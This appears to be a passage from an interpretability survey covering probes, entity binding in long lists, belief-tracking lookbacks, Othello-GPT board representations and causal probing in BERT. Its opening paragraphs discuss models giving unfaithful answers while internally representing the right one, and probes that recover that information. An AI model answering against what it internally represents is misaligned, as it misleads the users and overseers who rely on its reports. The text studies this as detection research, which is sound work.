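The researchers trained the probes only on the English templates, so an overlap of 0.90 on stories is impressive. The probes still made at least one mistake in almost half of the stories. When the model's answers were unreliable, the probes recovered far more information than questioning the model did. Instructing the model to answer the opposite barely changed how well the probes did.

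Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often represent a text faithfully even when they answer unfaithfully. But two of their tests make this outcome fairly likely from the start, because a model that has learned to avoid the right answer, or has instructions to reverse it, benefits from working out the right answer first.

Their test of gender bias is harder, because a stereotype can affect how the model understands the text. The passages state the gender of people in stereotypically male or female occupations, sometimes contradicting the stereotype. The probes were much less biased than the model's answers, but still biased. The model seems to sometimes link the occupation to the wrong gender in its activations, and a probe that reads those activations accurately will repeat the mistake.

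The tool also works only for a fixed list of names and attributes. When a passage described three people, its similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third. The swaps had moved the third tag successfully, so the subspace contained the necessary information. Feng and colleagues think the subspace may also include directions unrelated to binding, or miss some that the model uses.

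## How language models link entities in long lists

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in passages about two or three people. In lists that short, a model can retrieve an answer by its position. If the question is about the second person, the model retrieves the second attribute. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 items. Retrieval by position became unreliable in the middle of long lists, where models relied more on two other mechanisms.

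### Three ways to find an answer

Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about one of the pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms it could use:

- **Positional:** the model works out which pair the question is about (the second, for example) and retrieves the answer from the pair in that place.
- **Lexical:** the model searches for the answer by its partner word. To find what Ann loves, it looks for the token whose activations contain "Ann".
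- **Reflexive:** the model follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer's token.

These models need the third mechanism because a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. When the model processes "ale", it has already read "Ann", so it can store "Ann" in the activations for "ale". A later search for "Ann" will then find "ale". But if the question is "Who loves ale?", the answer is "Ann", which the model processed before "ale". The activations for "Ann" can't contain "ale", so a search for "ale" can't find them.

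A pointer avoids this problem. "Ann" produces a pointer to itself, and "ale" copies it. When "ale" appears again in the question, the model picks up the pointer from the first "ale" and follows it back to "Ann".

### A counterfactual pair for the three mechanisms

All three mechanisms give the right answer on an ordinary list, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed counterfactual pairs to distinguish them:

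| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They swapped the residual stream vector at the last token. The prediction depends on what this vector carries:

| What the vector carries | How the model uses it in the base | Prediction |
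|---|---|---|
| The second place in the list | The second pair is Joe and jam | jam |
| The partner word "Ann" | Ann is paired with ale | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | "Pie" is in the third pair | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | The question is still about Tim | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the model would also give it if the vector contained the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. The researchers therefore changed Ann's item in the source to "cod", which does not appear in the base. If the vector contained the answer itself, the model would output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have no match in the base.

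Gemma-2-2B did not output "cod" after the swap at the layer used in the main experiment, but it did after the swap one layer later. The later result rules out the possibility that the model simply avoids words missing from the text. It also shows that the experiment works only in a narrow range of layers, since a researcher who chose the next layer would find the retrieved answer and could mistake it for a pointer.

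In another check, they blocked the last token from attending to the answer's token. This stopped the model from giving the source's answer after a swap at the earlier layer. The model still gave that answer after a swap at the later layer, by which point it no longer needed to look the answer up.

### What happens in the middle of the list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their ten tasks included objects in boxes, musicians and their instruments, and entries in a programming dictionary. They ran all ten tasks on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and compared all nine models on the box and music tasks.

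In lists of 20, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end but explained only about 20% of the models' behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers came from the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Some matched none of the three predictions but were close to the position that the swap had transferred, as if the positional information were imprecise.

Probes showed the same problem. They could easily identify the first and last positions from the model's activations, but the middle positions overlapped, and more so as the list grew. Longer lists also contain more text, so the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of 20-item lists. The padding had little effect, which suggests that the number of items matters more than the number of words.

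How much models relied on the lexical versus the reflexive mechanism depended on the answer's position in its group. Most of the tasks have groups of three, such as a person, a kind of music and an instrument. Models mainly used the pointer when the answer came first, the partner words when it came last, and both when it was in the middle. We would expect this if the pointer exists because a token cannot attend to later ones.

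### A weighted sum of the three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms into one high-level model that predicts the probability of each item in the list. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the places in the base list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The score for the item in place i is

$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{lex}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{ref}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

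The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so nearby items also get a higher score. Its width is a quadratic function of $i_P$ and can be larger in the middle of the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single item, by an amount that depends on that item's position in the list.

For a list of 20, this formula has 44 adjustable numbers: one positional weight, three for the width of the curve, and 20 weights for each of the other two mechanisms. The researchers made 150 swaps in Gemma-2-2B for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three places, averaged the model's probabilities for each combination, and fitted the formula to 70% of the averages.

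Jensen–Shannon similarity measures the match. It is 1 for identical probability distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The table breaks down the scores on the music task by which member of the group the question asks for.

| High-level model | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
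| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Bell curve around the position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All three, but with an exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The "95% agreement" that the paper reports is the full model's average score of 0.95, not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts correctly. Giving every item the same probability scores about 0.5, so the scale is less demanding than it might seem. The earlier view, that models use only an exact position, scores below this baseline because it puts all the probability on one item, which is often the wrong one.

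The formula did about as well on a sports task and in Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored between 0.92 and 0.95. Its weights were refitted for these tests, so the results show that the same formula works in several cases, but not that one set of weights does.

### Longer and more natural text

Because real text rarely consists of one uninterrupted list, Gur-Arieh and colleagues placed filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the pairs and repeated the swaps on Gemma-2-2B with the box task. The balance between the mechanisms stayed similar when the filler made the text up to about ten times longer. In even longer texts, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the model relied slightly more on position.

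The positional signal also became more blurred. With 10,000 tokens of padding, it had almost disappeared for every item in the first half of the list except the first. The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long document.

They also varied the wording of each pair, with phrases such as "was left in" and "ended up in", and got the same results in both Gemma and Qwen. But they wrote filler sentences that contained nothing for the model to link. An ordinary document would mention many other people and objects, which might compete with those in the list.

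### Different causal models for different inputs

The weighted sum builds on *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025). That paper uses different high-level models for different inputs when a single model predicts only some of the swaps correctly.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. They used DAS to look for each number, each sum of two numbers and the total in every layer. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were separate. By layer 11, only the total remained. Between those layers, most of the high-level models were partly accurate, as if the network had completed more of the sum on some inputs than on others.

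A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and assigns a high-level model to each. For example, the network might add x and y first when x is at most 3, add y and z first when x is between 4 and 6, and add all three together when x is larger.

One of the options is a trivial model whose only variable is the total, so it describes no intermediate steps. It passed every test in every layer. The researchers can therefore make a combined model as accurate as they like by assigning more inputs to the trivial one, but the combined model then explains less. They call the share of inputs assigned to the other models the hypothesis's strength, and they call the hypothesis's IIA its faithfulness.

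To find the strongest hypothesis at a given level of faithfulness, Pîslar and colleagues tested swaps between every pair of inputs. For each high-level model, they started with the inputs that had the most successful swaps and added others as long as the group's IIA stayed above the chosen threshold. They kept the largest group, removed its inputs, and repeated the procedure on the rest.

In layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones at thresholds of 90% to 100%, but not at 80%.

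The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". One high-level model has a variable for X itself, and another has a variable for X after applying any "not" directly before it. In layer 10, each model covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs with an IIA of 100%. Together they covered 75%. A different pair covered 88%, although neither model in that pair covered half on its own.

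Some improvement is built into this method. The procedure starts with the largest group any single model can cover and then adds more, so a combination can never cover less than its best member. The IIA also counts only swaps between inputs in the same group. The size of the gain is still informative, since two wrong models would not necessarily cover 88% of the inputs together.

The bigger weakness is that the procedure returns a list of inputs instead of a rule. In the example above, the size of x determines which method the network uses, which can be checked on new inputs. A list of inputs chosen because the swaps succeeded can't be used to predict which method the network will use on other inputs. Earlier results had clearer boundaries, such as the transformer that used a shortcut when the answer was in the first line of a program.

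### Explanation or curve fit

The weighted sum makes predictions for every input, but its weights come from the behaviour it is meant to explain. A formula with enough adjustable numbers could match the network's output without describing how the network works.

Memorisation is unlikely, because 44 numbers could not store 8,000 separate distributions. However, the test was fairly easy because it used new combinations of places whose weights had all been fitted already. It mainly shows that the three contributions roughly add up. Averaging also hides what happens in individual prompts. A model that used position in half the prompts and a pointer in the other half could produce the same average as one that mixed the two in every prompt.

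The swaps revealed that when the lexical and reflexive mechanisms selected items close together, the pointer suppressed the influence of the partner word. The formula also cannot represent this effect, because it is a sum of separate terms, yet it still scores 0.95. A formula can therefore score high on this measure despite a known mistake about how the mechanisms interact.

The best evidence that the terms describe real mechanisms comes from experiments that don't involve the fitted weights. According to the proposed account, the model has to fetch a pointer from the list but can get the partner word from the question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by blocking attention. When the answer came first in its pair, they stopped the queried word from attending to its earlier mention and to the token just after it, and accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came second, they stopped the queried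 word from attending to any of the listed items, and accuracy was still 90%.

A more complete explanation would identify the components that carry out each step. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) did this for a related task, in which a text lists the contents of three boxes and then swaps two of them. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of heads.

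The researchers also copied the attention pattern of one group of these heads from another text. If the answer was in a different place there, the model became more likely to choose the object in that place in the original text. If only the objects were different, the model became barely more likely to choose the new object. The heads therefore seem to select a place in the text, regardless of which object is there. Similar evidence for each mechanism in a 20-item list would make the weights easier to interpret, because researchers could compare them with the activity of particular heads.

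Another test is whether the mechanisms predict something new. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied the same kind of counterfactual pair to 22 models and 29 tasks. They compared models that encode token position the same way in every layer, like those in the original study, with newer designs that vary or omit this encoding in some layers. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was at least 0.59 in all 13 models with uniform encoding and at most 0.53 in all nine newer models. The three mechanisms appeared in both groups, but their balance depended on the design.

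The two groups differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also examined small models that another team had trained identically except for their attention design. One encodes position in every layer. The other does so only in layers that attend to the nearest 128 tokens. These are the results for the versions trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens:

| | Position encoded in every layer | Position encoded only in local layers |
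|---|---|---|
| Ratio of positional to other answers | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy of a probe for place in the list (%) | 94.8 | 82.7 |
| Finding several values for one key (%) | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| Finding the values for several keys (%) | 35.0 | 85.7 |
| Finding one key among four, no words shared (%) | 97.0 | 88.2 |
| The same, with two of four words shared (%) | 84.6 | 57.4 |

A third model, which also had local layers but encoded position in all of them, did not have the lower ratio. Limiting attention to nearby tokens was therefore not enough to cause the shift.

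The last two tests checked the prediction that a model searching by content would have more trouble with keys that resemble each other. The gap between the two models widened from 9 to 27 points when the keys shared two words, then narrowed again with three shared words, when both models did badly. This supports the idea that the proportions describe something real about retrieval, but it isn't conclusive, because the change in design could have affected performance in some other way.

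In the small models, between 17% and 32% of answers after a swap matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions. The weighted sum also doesn't predict how long a list a model can handle. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, found that recall in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters fell halfway to chance at three to six pairs, while a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached the test's limit of 24. An account of the mechanisms that predicted this difference from a model's activations would be much harder to dismiss as a curve fit.

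## Tracking what characters in a story believe

Language models also have to link facts to people when the characters in a story know different things. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others believe, know or want. In their standard test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. A child passes by saying that the character believes the object is still where they left it.

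In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote a high-level model of how a language model might answer questions about beliefs and tested it with interchange interventions.

### Stories with two characters

In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to answer what one of them believes one of the containers holds. Some stories add who can see whom, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." These are the right answers:

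| Question | No visibility sentences | Bob can see Carla, but not the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, bottle | beer | beer |
| Bob, cup | unknown | coffee |
| Carla, bottle | unknown | unknown |
| Carla, cup | coffee | coffee |

The prompt also gives the rules. Characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container.

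Prakash and colleagues studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. These models answered 88–97% of the questions correctly, with or without the visibility sentences. Many other models did much worse, including Gemma-3-27B, which scored 53% without the sentences and 39% with them. Llama-3.1-405B is several times larger than the 70-billion-parameter models used in other large tests of this kind. The researchers ran it remotely through NDIF and swapped only whole vectors.

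### How a lookback works

The question comes after the story, so Prakash and colleagues propose that the model labels information it may need and later uses a copy of the label to find it. They call this a lookback:

1. At an early token, the model computes a reference, such as "first character".
2. Attention heads copy the reference to a later token that holds useful information. This copy is the address, and the information beside it is the payload.
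3. Attention heads also copy the reference to the token where the model will need the payload. This copy is the pointer.
4. At that token, an attention head finds the address that matches the pointer and copies the payload from there.

Let $r_t$ be the residual stream vector that contains the pointer and $r_s$ the one that contains the address. The weight that the head gives to the address's token is proportional to

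$$\exp\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t) \cdot (W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are tables of weights learned in training and $d$ is the length of the vectors they produce. A matching pointer and address give a large value, so the head copies mostly from that token.

The high-level model's references are ordering IDs, which encode whether a character, container or drink comes first or second. Like binding IDs, they don't depend on which word is used. The table shows the variables for the question of what Carla believes the cup contains.

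| Variable | Value | Expected location |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs of characters and containers | Bob and bottle: first; Carla and cup: second | Names and containers |
| Binding address | At "beer": first character, first container; at "coffee": second, second | Drinks |
| Binding payload | At "beer": first drink; at "coffee": second drink | Drinks |
| Binding pointer | Second character, second container | Last token |
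| Answer pointer | Second drink | Last token |
| Answer address | At "beer": first drink; at "coffee": second drink | Drinks |
| Answer payload | The word "coffee" | Copied from the drink to the last token |

The model therefore performs two lookbacks. The binding lookback finds which drink goes with Carla and the cup, and the answer lookback retrieves the word for that drink.

### Testing the two lookbacks

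This counterfactual pair tests the answer lookback:

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with coffee | Carla, cup | coffee |
| Source | Carla fills a cup with tea | Bob fills a bottle with water | Carla, cup | tea |

The researchers swapped the vector at the last token. If that vector carries the retrieved word, the model should answer "tea". If it carries a pointer to the first drink, the answer should be "beer", which is wrong for both stories. If it carries only the names "Carla" and "cup", the answer should still be "coffee".

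In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, swapping the vector in layers 34 to 52 produced the answer "beer", and swapping it after layer 56 produced "tea". Swapping only a small subspace of the vector had the same effects. A vector that carried "first character, first container" would also produce "beer", so this pair can't show exactly where the binding lookback ends and the answer lookback begins.

To test the binding lookback, Prakash and colleagues reversed the order of the two sentences in the source story without changing any words. They then replaced the vectors for "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with the vectors for the same words in the source. Beer belongs to Bob in both stories, so a model that linked drinks directly to names would give the same answer. The high-level model predicts the other drink, because replacing the vectors exchanges the drinks' ordering IDs.

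Another experiment tested whether the address and pointer are copies of the same reference. The researchers swapped the ordering IDs at the names and containers. If the address and pointer are both copied from these IDs, they should change together and still match, so the answer should stay the same. If the researchers also hold the drinks' vectors fixed, only the pointer should change, and the model should retrieve the other drink. Both predictions were correct.

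| Variable | Tokens swapped | Layers where the prediction held best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs of characters and containers | Names and containers, with drinks held fixed | 20–34 |
| Binding address and payload | Drinks | 33–38 |
| Answer pointer | Last token | 34–52 |
| Answer payload | Last token | After 56 |

Each test used 80 pairs that the model answered correctly without a swap. Prakash and colleagues plot most IIA scores as curves, but state that all 80 swaps of the answer payload worked. The answer pointer also has strong support, because few other accounts would predict "beer". The evidence for the binding address and payload is less specific, because the experiment swapped them together and doesn't show that they are separate variables.

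The published pseudocode also has no rule for "unknown". If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer is "first character, second container", which matches neither address, and the pseudocode doesn't specify what happens next.

### When one character can see another

If Bob can see Carla, the model has to use what Carla did to answer a question about what Bob believes. Prakash and colleagues propose that it does this with a third lookback. The sentence saying that Bob can see Carla produces a visibility ID. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer. The payload gives the model information about Carla that it can use to answer the question about Bob.

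They tested this with a base story in which one character can't see the other and a source story in which she can. A successful swap changes the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Swapping the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and swapping the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, the swap worked only when it included both sets of tokens.

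The researchers interpret the gap as a mismatch, since each swap alone changes only the address or only the pointer. But the same gap would appear if attention heads moved the information to the question in several steps between layers 24 and 31. A swap at the visibility sentence would then miss the information that had already moved, and a swap at the question would miss the information that had not yet arrived.

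The payload is also uncertain. Blocking attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences lowered the IIA, so Prakash and colleagues speculate that the payload is the ordering ID of the observed character. They say that stories with two characters aren't enough to determine whether this is right. Their pseudocode covers only stories without visibility sentences.

### Belief or bookkeeping

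Each container in the restaurant stories keeps its contents, so a character has either a true belief about them or no belief. A model could answer every question by recording who filled what and who was watching, without representing the difference between a belief and a fact. The prompt even gives the rule for when a character has a belief.

The stories in BigToM, an existing dataset, are more varied and do include false beliefs. Prakash and colleagues found similar effects in these stories in Llama-3-70B, with the answer pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the payload after layer 59. Swapping the relevant tokens between true-belief and false-belief stories also changed the answer as predicted. They call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't repeat all the experiments. The subspaces were very different from those in the restaurant stories, so a monitoring tool built on one set of stories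 might not work on the other.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested how models separate belief from reality. They used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." At the color's token, DAS found a subspace that controls the answer about Anna's belief. In Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, after a correction for random subspaces, this subspace had 87–95% as much control over answers about reality as over answers about belief, so it holds a color whether the text presents that color as a belief or as reality.

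In one of the Qwen models, a probe on the same token classified with perfect accuracy whether the color came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. But the subspace that controls the color does not select between belief and reality.

Steele and colleagues located that selection at the last token of the question. Suppose the base text about Anna ends with "The cup is", which the model normally completes with "red", the cup's real color. The source describes a belief about a different object in a different color, such as a green bowl. If a swap transfers the color, the model should answer "green", but if it transfers only the choice of belief over reality, the model should answer "blue", the color Anna believes the cup to be. Every such swap produced the believed color from the base text. Swaps from a source about reality made the model answer questions about belief with the real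 color, through a largely separate subspace.

They also erased the belief subspace in OLMo-2-7B without swapping anything, and accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0%. They take this as proof that the model normally uses the subspace. Erasing a misleading direction can have the same effect, but such directions are less likely in the residual stream, where these subspaces are. The swaps also rule out the simplest alternative, that the subspace carries a color.

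The mechanism may not be specific to belief. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), trained a subspace to control colors in hypothetical situations, and it also controlled colors in beliefs, dreams and the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect on the type of text used in training, transfer between types averaged 0.71 to 0.89 in three small models. Each text gives only one alternative to reality, so the subspace might just encode "the other color".

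Other parts of a model may be more specific. *Mechanist* (2026) reports attention heads in Pythia models that are involved in processing personal beliefs or beliefs attributed to others, and similar heads in OLMo. Masking these heads affected the model's ability to handle the corresponding type of belief.

A model's representation of a character's belief should affect what the model infers as well as what it reports. The companion paper tested reports and inferences separately, using texts about object colors rather than beliefs. The texts gave a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, while red and brown ones go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping one subspace always changed the color the model reported but never changed its answer about who received the object. Swapping another subspace always changed the recipient but changed the reported color only 32% of the time. Similarly, a subspace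 that controls what a model reports about Anna's belief might not control its predictions about what she will do. The restaurant stories do not test this.

### Harder stories

Small changes to a story can reveal whether a model relies on the usual form of the test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example from Ullman's 2023 work, in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". It notes that GPT-3.5 often recognised false beliefs in the original stories but failed on changed versions, such as one where the bag is transparent. The restaurant stories always use opaque containers, so they don't test this change.

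Some probing results show the same weakness inside models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), representations of the true situation are fairly stable, but representations of another person's belief change with irrelevant prompt details.

The three models that Prakash and colleagues studied could not reliably answer questions about three-character stories that included visibility sentences. They still answered correctly when no character could see another, and Qwen2.5-14B used the same two lookbacks in that case.

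Nested beliefs are harder still. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question with several levels of belief can nevertheless be easy, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. If all three were watching together when the cake was last moved, that one event settles the answer. In Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, only 2.5% of the questions with four levels of belief required a different event for each level.

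You et al. wrote stories in which every level does require its own event. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning. They also gave three of the stories to 20 people, who couldn't reread them while answering.

| Accuracy (%) | One level | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
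| Average of the four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

With extended reasoning, the models' average at four levels rose to 60.5%. The low scores therefore reflect only what the models can do when they answer directly.

The researchers then examined direct answers from Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. At four levels, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were right for a shorter version of the question, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. To find which paragraph an answer relied on, they blocked attention to one paragraph at a time. When the answer was right, blocking the paragraph that settled the full question had the largest effect. When the model had answered a shorter question, blocking the paragraph that settled that shorter question had the largest effect in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, and blocking the one that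 settled the full question made almost no difference.

These errors resemble those of a lookup with part of the address missing, although You and colleagues did not test for ordering IDs or lookbacks. They also found that information about each character moved directly from that character's name to the last token, with little sign that it passed through the other names. They caution that this doesn't rule out an intermediate representation of the nested belief.

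You et al. had a language model convert each of these stories into a list of who had seen or heard what, then used a simple program to look up the answer. On one set of 90 questions, the program scored 73% with lists written by models and 100% with correct lists. Even in stories like these, a system may therefore be able to track beliefs using only accurate records of what each character saw or heard, but the records have to cover what characters know about one another as well as who filled which cup.

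## The board state inside a network that plays Othello

Most of the high-level models so far describe steps in a computation, such as a sum or a lookup. A high-level model can also describe the state of a world that the network never observes. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard test case for this, Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

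In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the enclosed discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of who played where doesn't directly show the current board.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each square is one token, and nothing in the input indicates that A4 is next to B4. After training, the network's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that start with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

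### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues looked for the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at the latest move. They tried linear probes and non-linear probes with a hidden layer. The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

| Network | Linear probe (%) | Non-linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
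| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The non-linear probe did badly on the untrained network, so the probe wasn't computing the board from the moves by itself. But reading the activations with a probe can't show whether the network uses the board to choose moves. Li and colleagues therefore used the probe to edit the activations, an example of causal probing.

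Suppose Black is to move, A1 is black, B1 is white and C1 is empty. Black can play C1 because this encloses the white disc. If B1 were black, C1 would be illegal unless it enclosed a white disc in some other direction. Editing the network's internal representation of B1 should therefore change which moves the network predicts, even though the input moves stay the same.

To make the edit, the researchers kept the probe fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the activation x until the probe reported the desired board B′:

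$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial\,\text{Loss}(\text{probe}(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here α sets the size of each adjustment. Editing one layer was not very effective, because later layers also receive information from activations that still represent the old board. Editing five layers in turn gave the best results. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the layers to scratch paper on which the network builds and uses its model of the board. On this view, one layer may be enough to read the model but not to control it.

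Li and colleagues then took as many of the network's top-ranked moves as there were legal moves on the edited board. They counted each legal move missing from this list and each illegal move on it as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it, so the network wasn't just recalling positions from its training.

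### Black or white, mine or the opponent's

Since linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent. These are the accuracies at the best layer:

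| Labels | Probe | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0 |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 98.7 |
| Mine, opponent's, empty | Linear | 99.6 |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. Now suppose the network stores m and t along two separate directions. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, am + bt + c, and would have to make it positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

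| Owner | Turn | Colour | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine (m = 1) | Black (t = 1) | Black | a + b + c |
| Opponent's (m = −1) | White (t = −1) | Black | −a − b + c |
| Mine (m = 1) | White (t = −1) | White | a − b + c |
| Opponent's (m = −1) | Black (t = 1) | White | −a + b + c |

The first two sums add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive, but the last two also add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative. Therefore no weights work, but a probe with a hidden layer can combine m and t to recover the colour.

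The linear probe's 75% accuracy was also weaker evidence than it looks. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well a linear classifier can guess the board from simple facts about each square, such as who played there and how long ago, without working out which discs have changed colour. He then measured how much the network's activations improved this guess.

| Labels | Guess without flips (%) | Linear probe (%) | Gain from adding activations to the guess (points) |
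|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 76.2 | 74.5 | −0.1 |
| Mine, opponent's, empty | 80.3 | 98.6 | 18.0 |

A linear probe therefore provides no evidence that the network has computed any flips with the first set of labels, but recovers nearly all of them with the second.

Nanda and colleagues could also edit the network's board state much more simply, without gradient descent, by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "opponent's" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer.

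| Edit | Errors without it | Gradient descent on the non-linear probe | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The original description had nearly the right content, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels. But it was wrong about how the network encodes that content, since the network has no single direction for "black". The first edits worked despite this error. On any given turn, making a disc black means making it either "mine" or "the opponent's", and gradient descent on a flexible probe can probably find whichever change is needed.

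Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A person watching a game sees black and white discs, but the rules treat both players identically. A network that only predicts legal moves can therefore use the same computation for both players if it tracks whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. The example complicates the debate over linear representations, because a variable that seems to be represented non-linearly may turn out to be represented linearly when researchers define it differently.

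### How precisely an edit changes one property

Causal probing has two main forms. One gives a property a new value, as in the Othello edits, and the other removes the property to see what the network can no longer do. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the second form under that name. The researchers erased part-of-speech information from BERT's activations and measured the effect on BERT's word predictions. They found that a probe can easily read a property that the network doesn't use for its main task.

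Removing a disc in Othello sets the square to "empty", which is one of its three normal values. This differs from amnesic probing, which would remove all of the network's information about whether the square is empty or whose disc is there.

Unlike an interchange intervention, causal probing doesn't need a source input or a counterfactual pair. But an edit might change the target property only partly, or change other properties too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both problems in BERT.

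Their task was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The edit should change whether BERT represents the subject, "boy", as singular or plural, while leaving its representation of "keys" alone. The researchers trained a separate set of probes on different data to check the edited activations, and computed three scores:

- **Completeness** is 1 if the checking probe reports exactly the intended value for the subject. For a removal, it should find all values equally likely.
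- **Selectivity** is 1 if the probe's report about the other noun doesn't change.
- **Reliability** combines completeness C and selectivity S as 2CS/(C + S). An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a reliability of 0 if its completeness is 0.

These are the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
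|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | New value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | New value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | New value, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | New value, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
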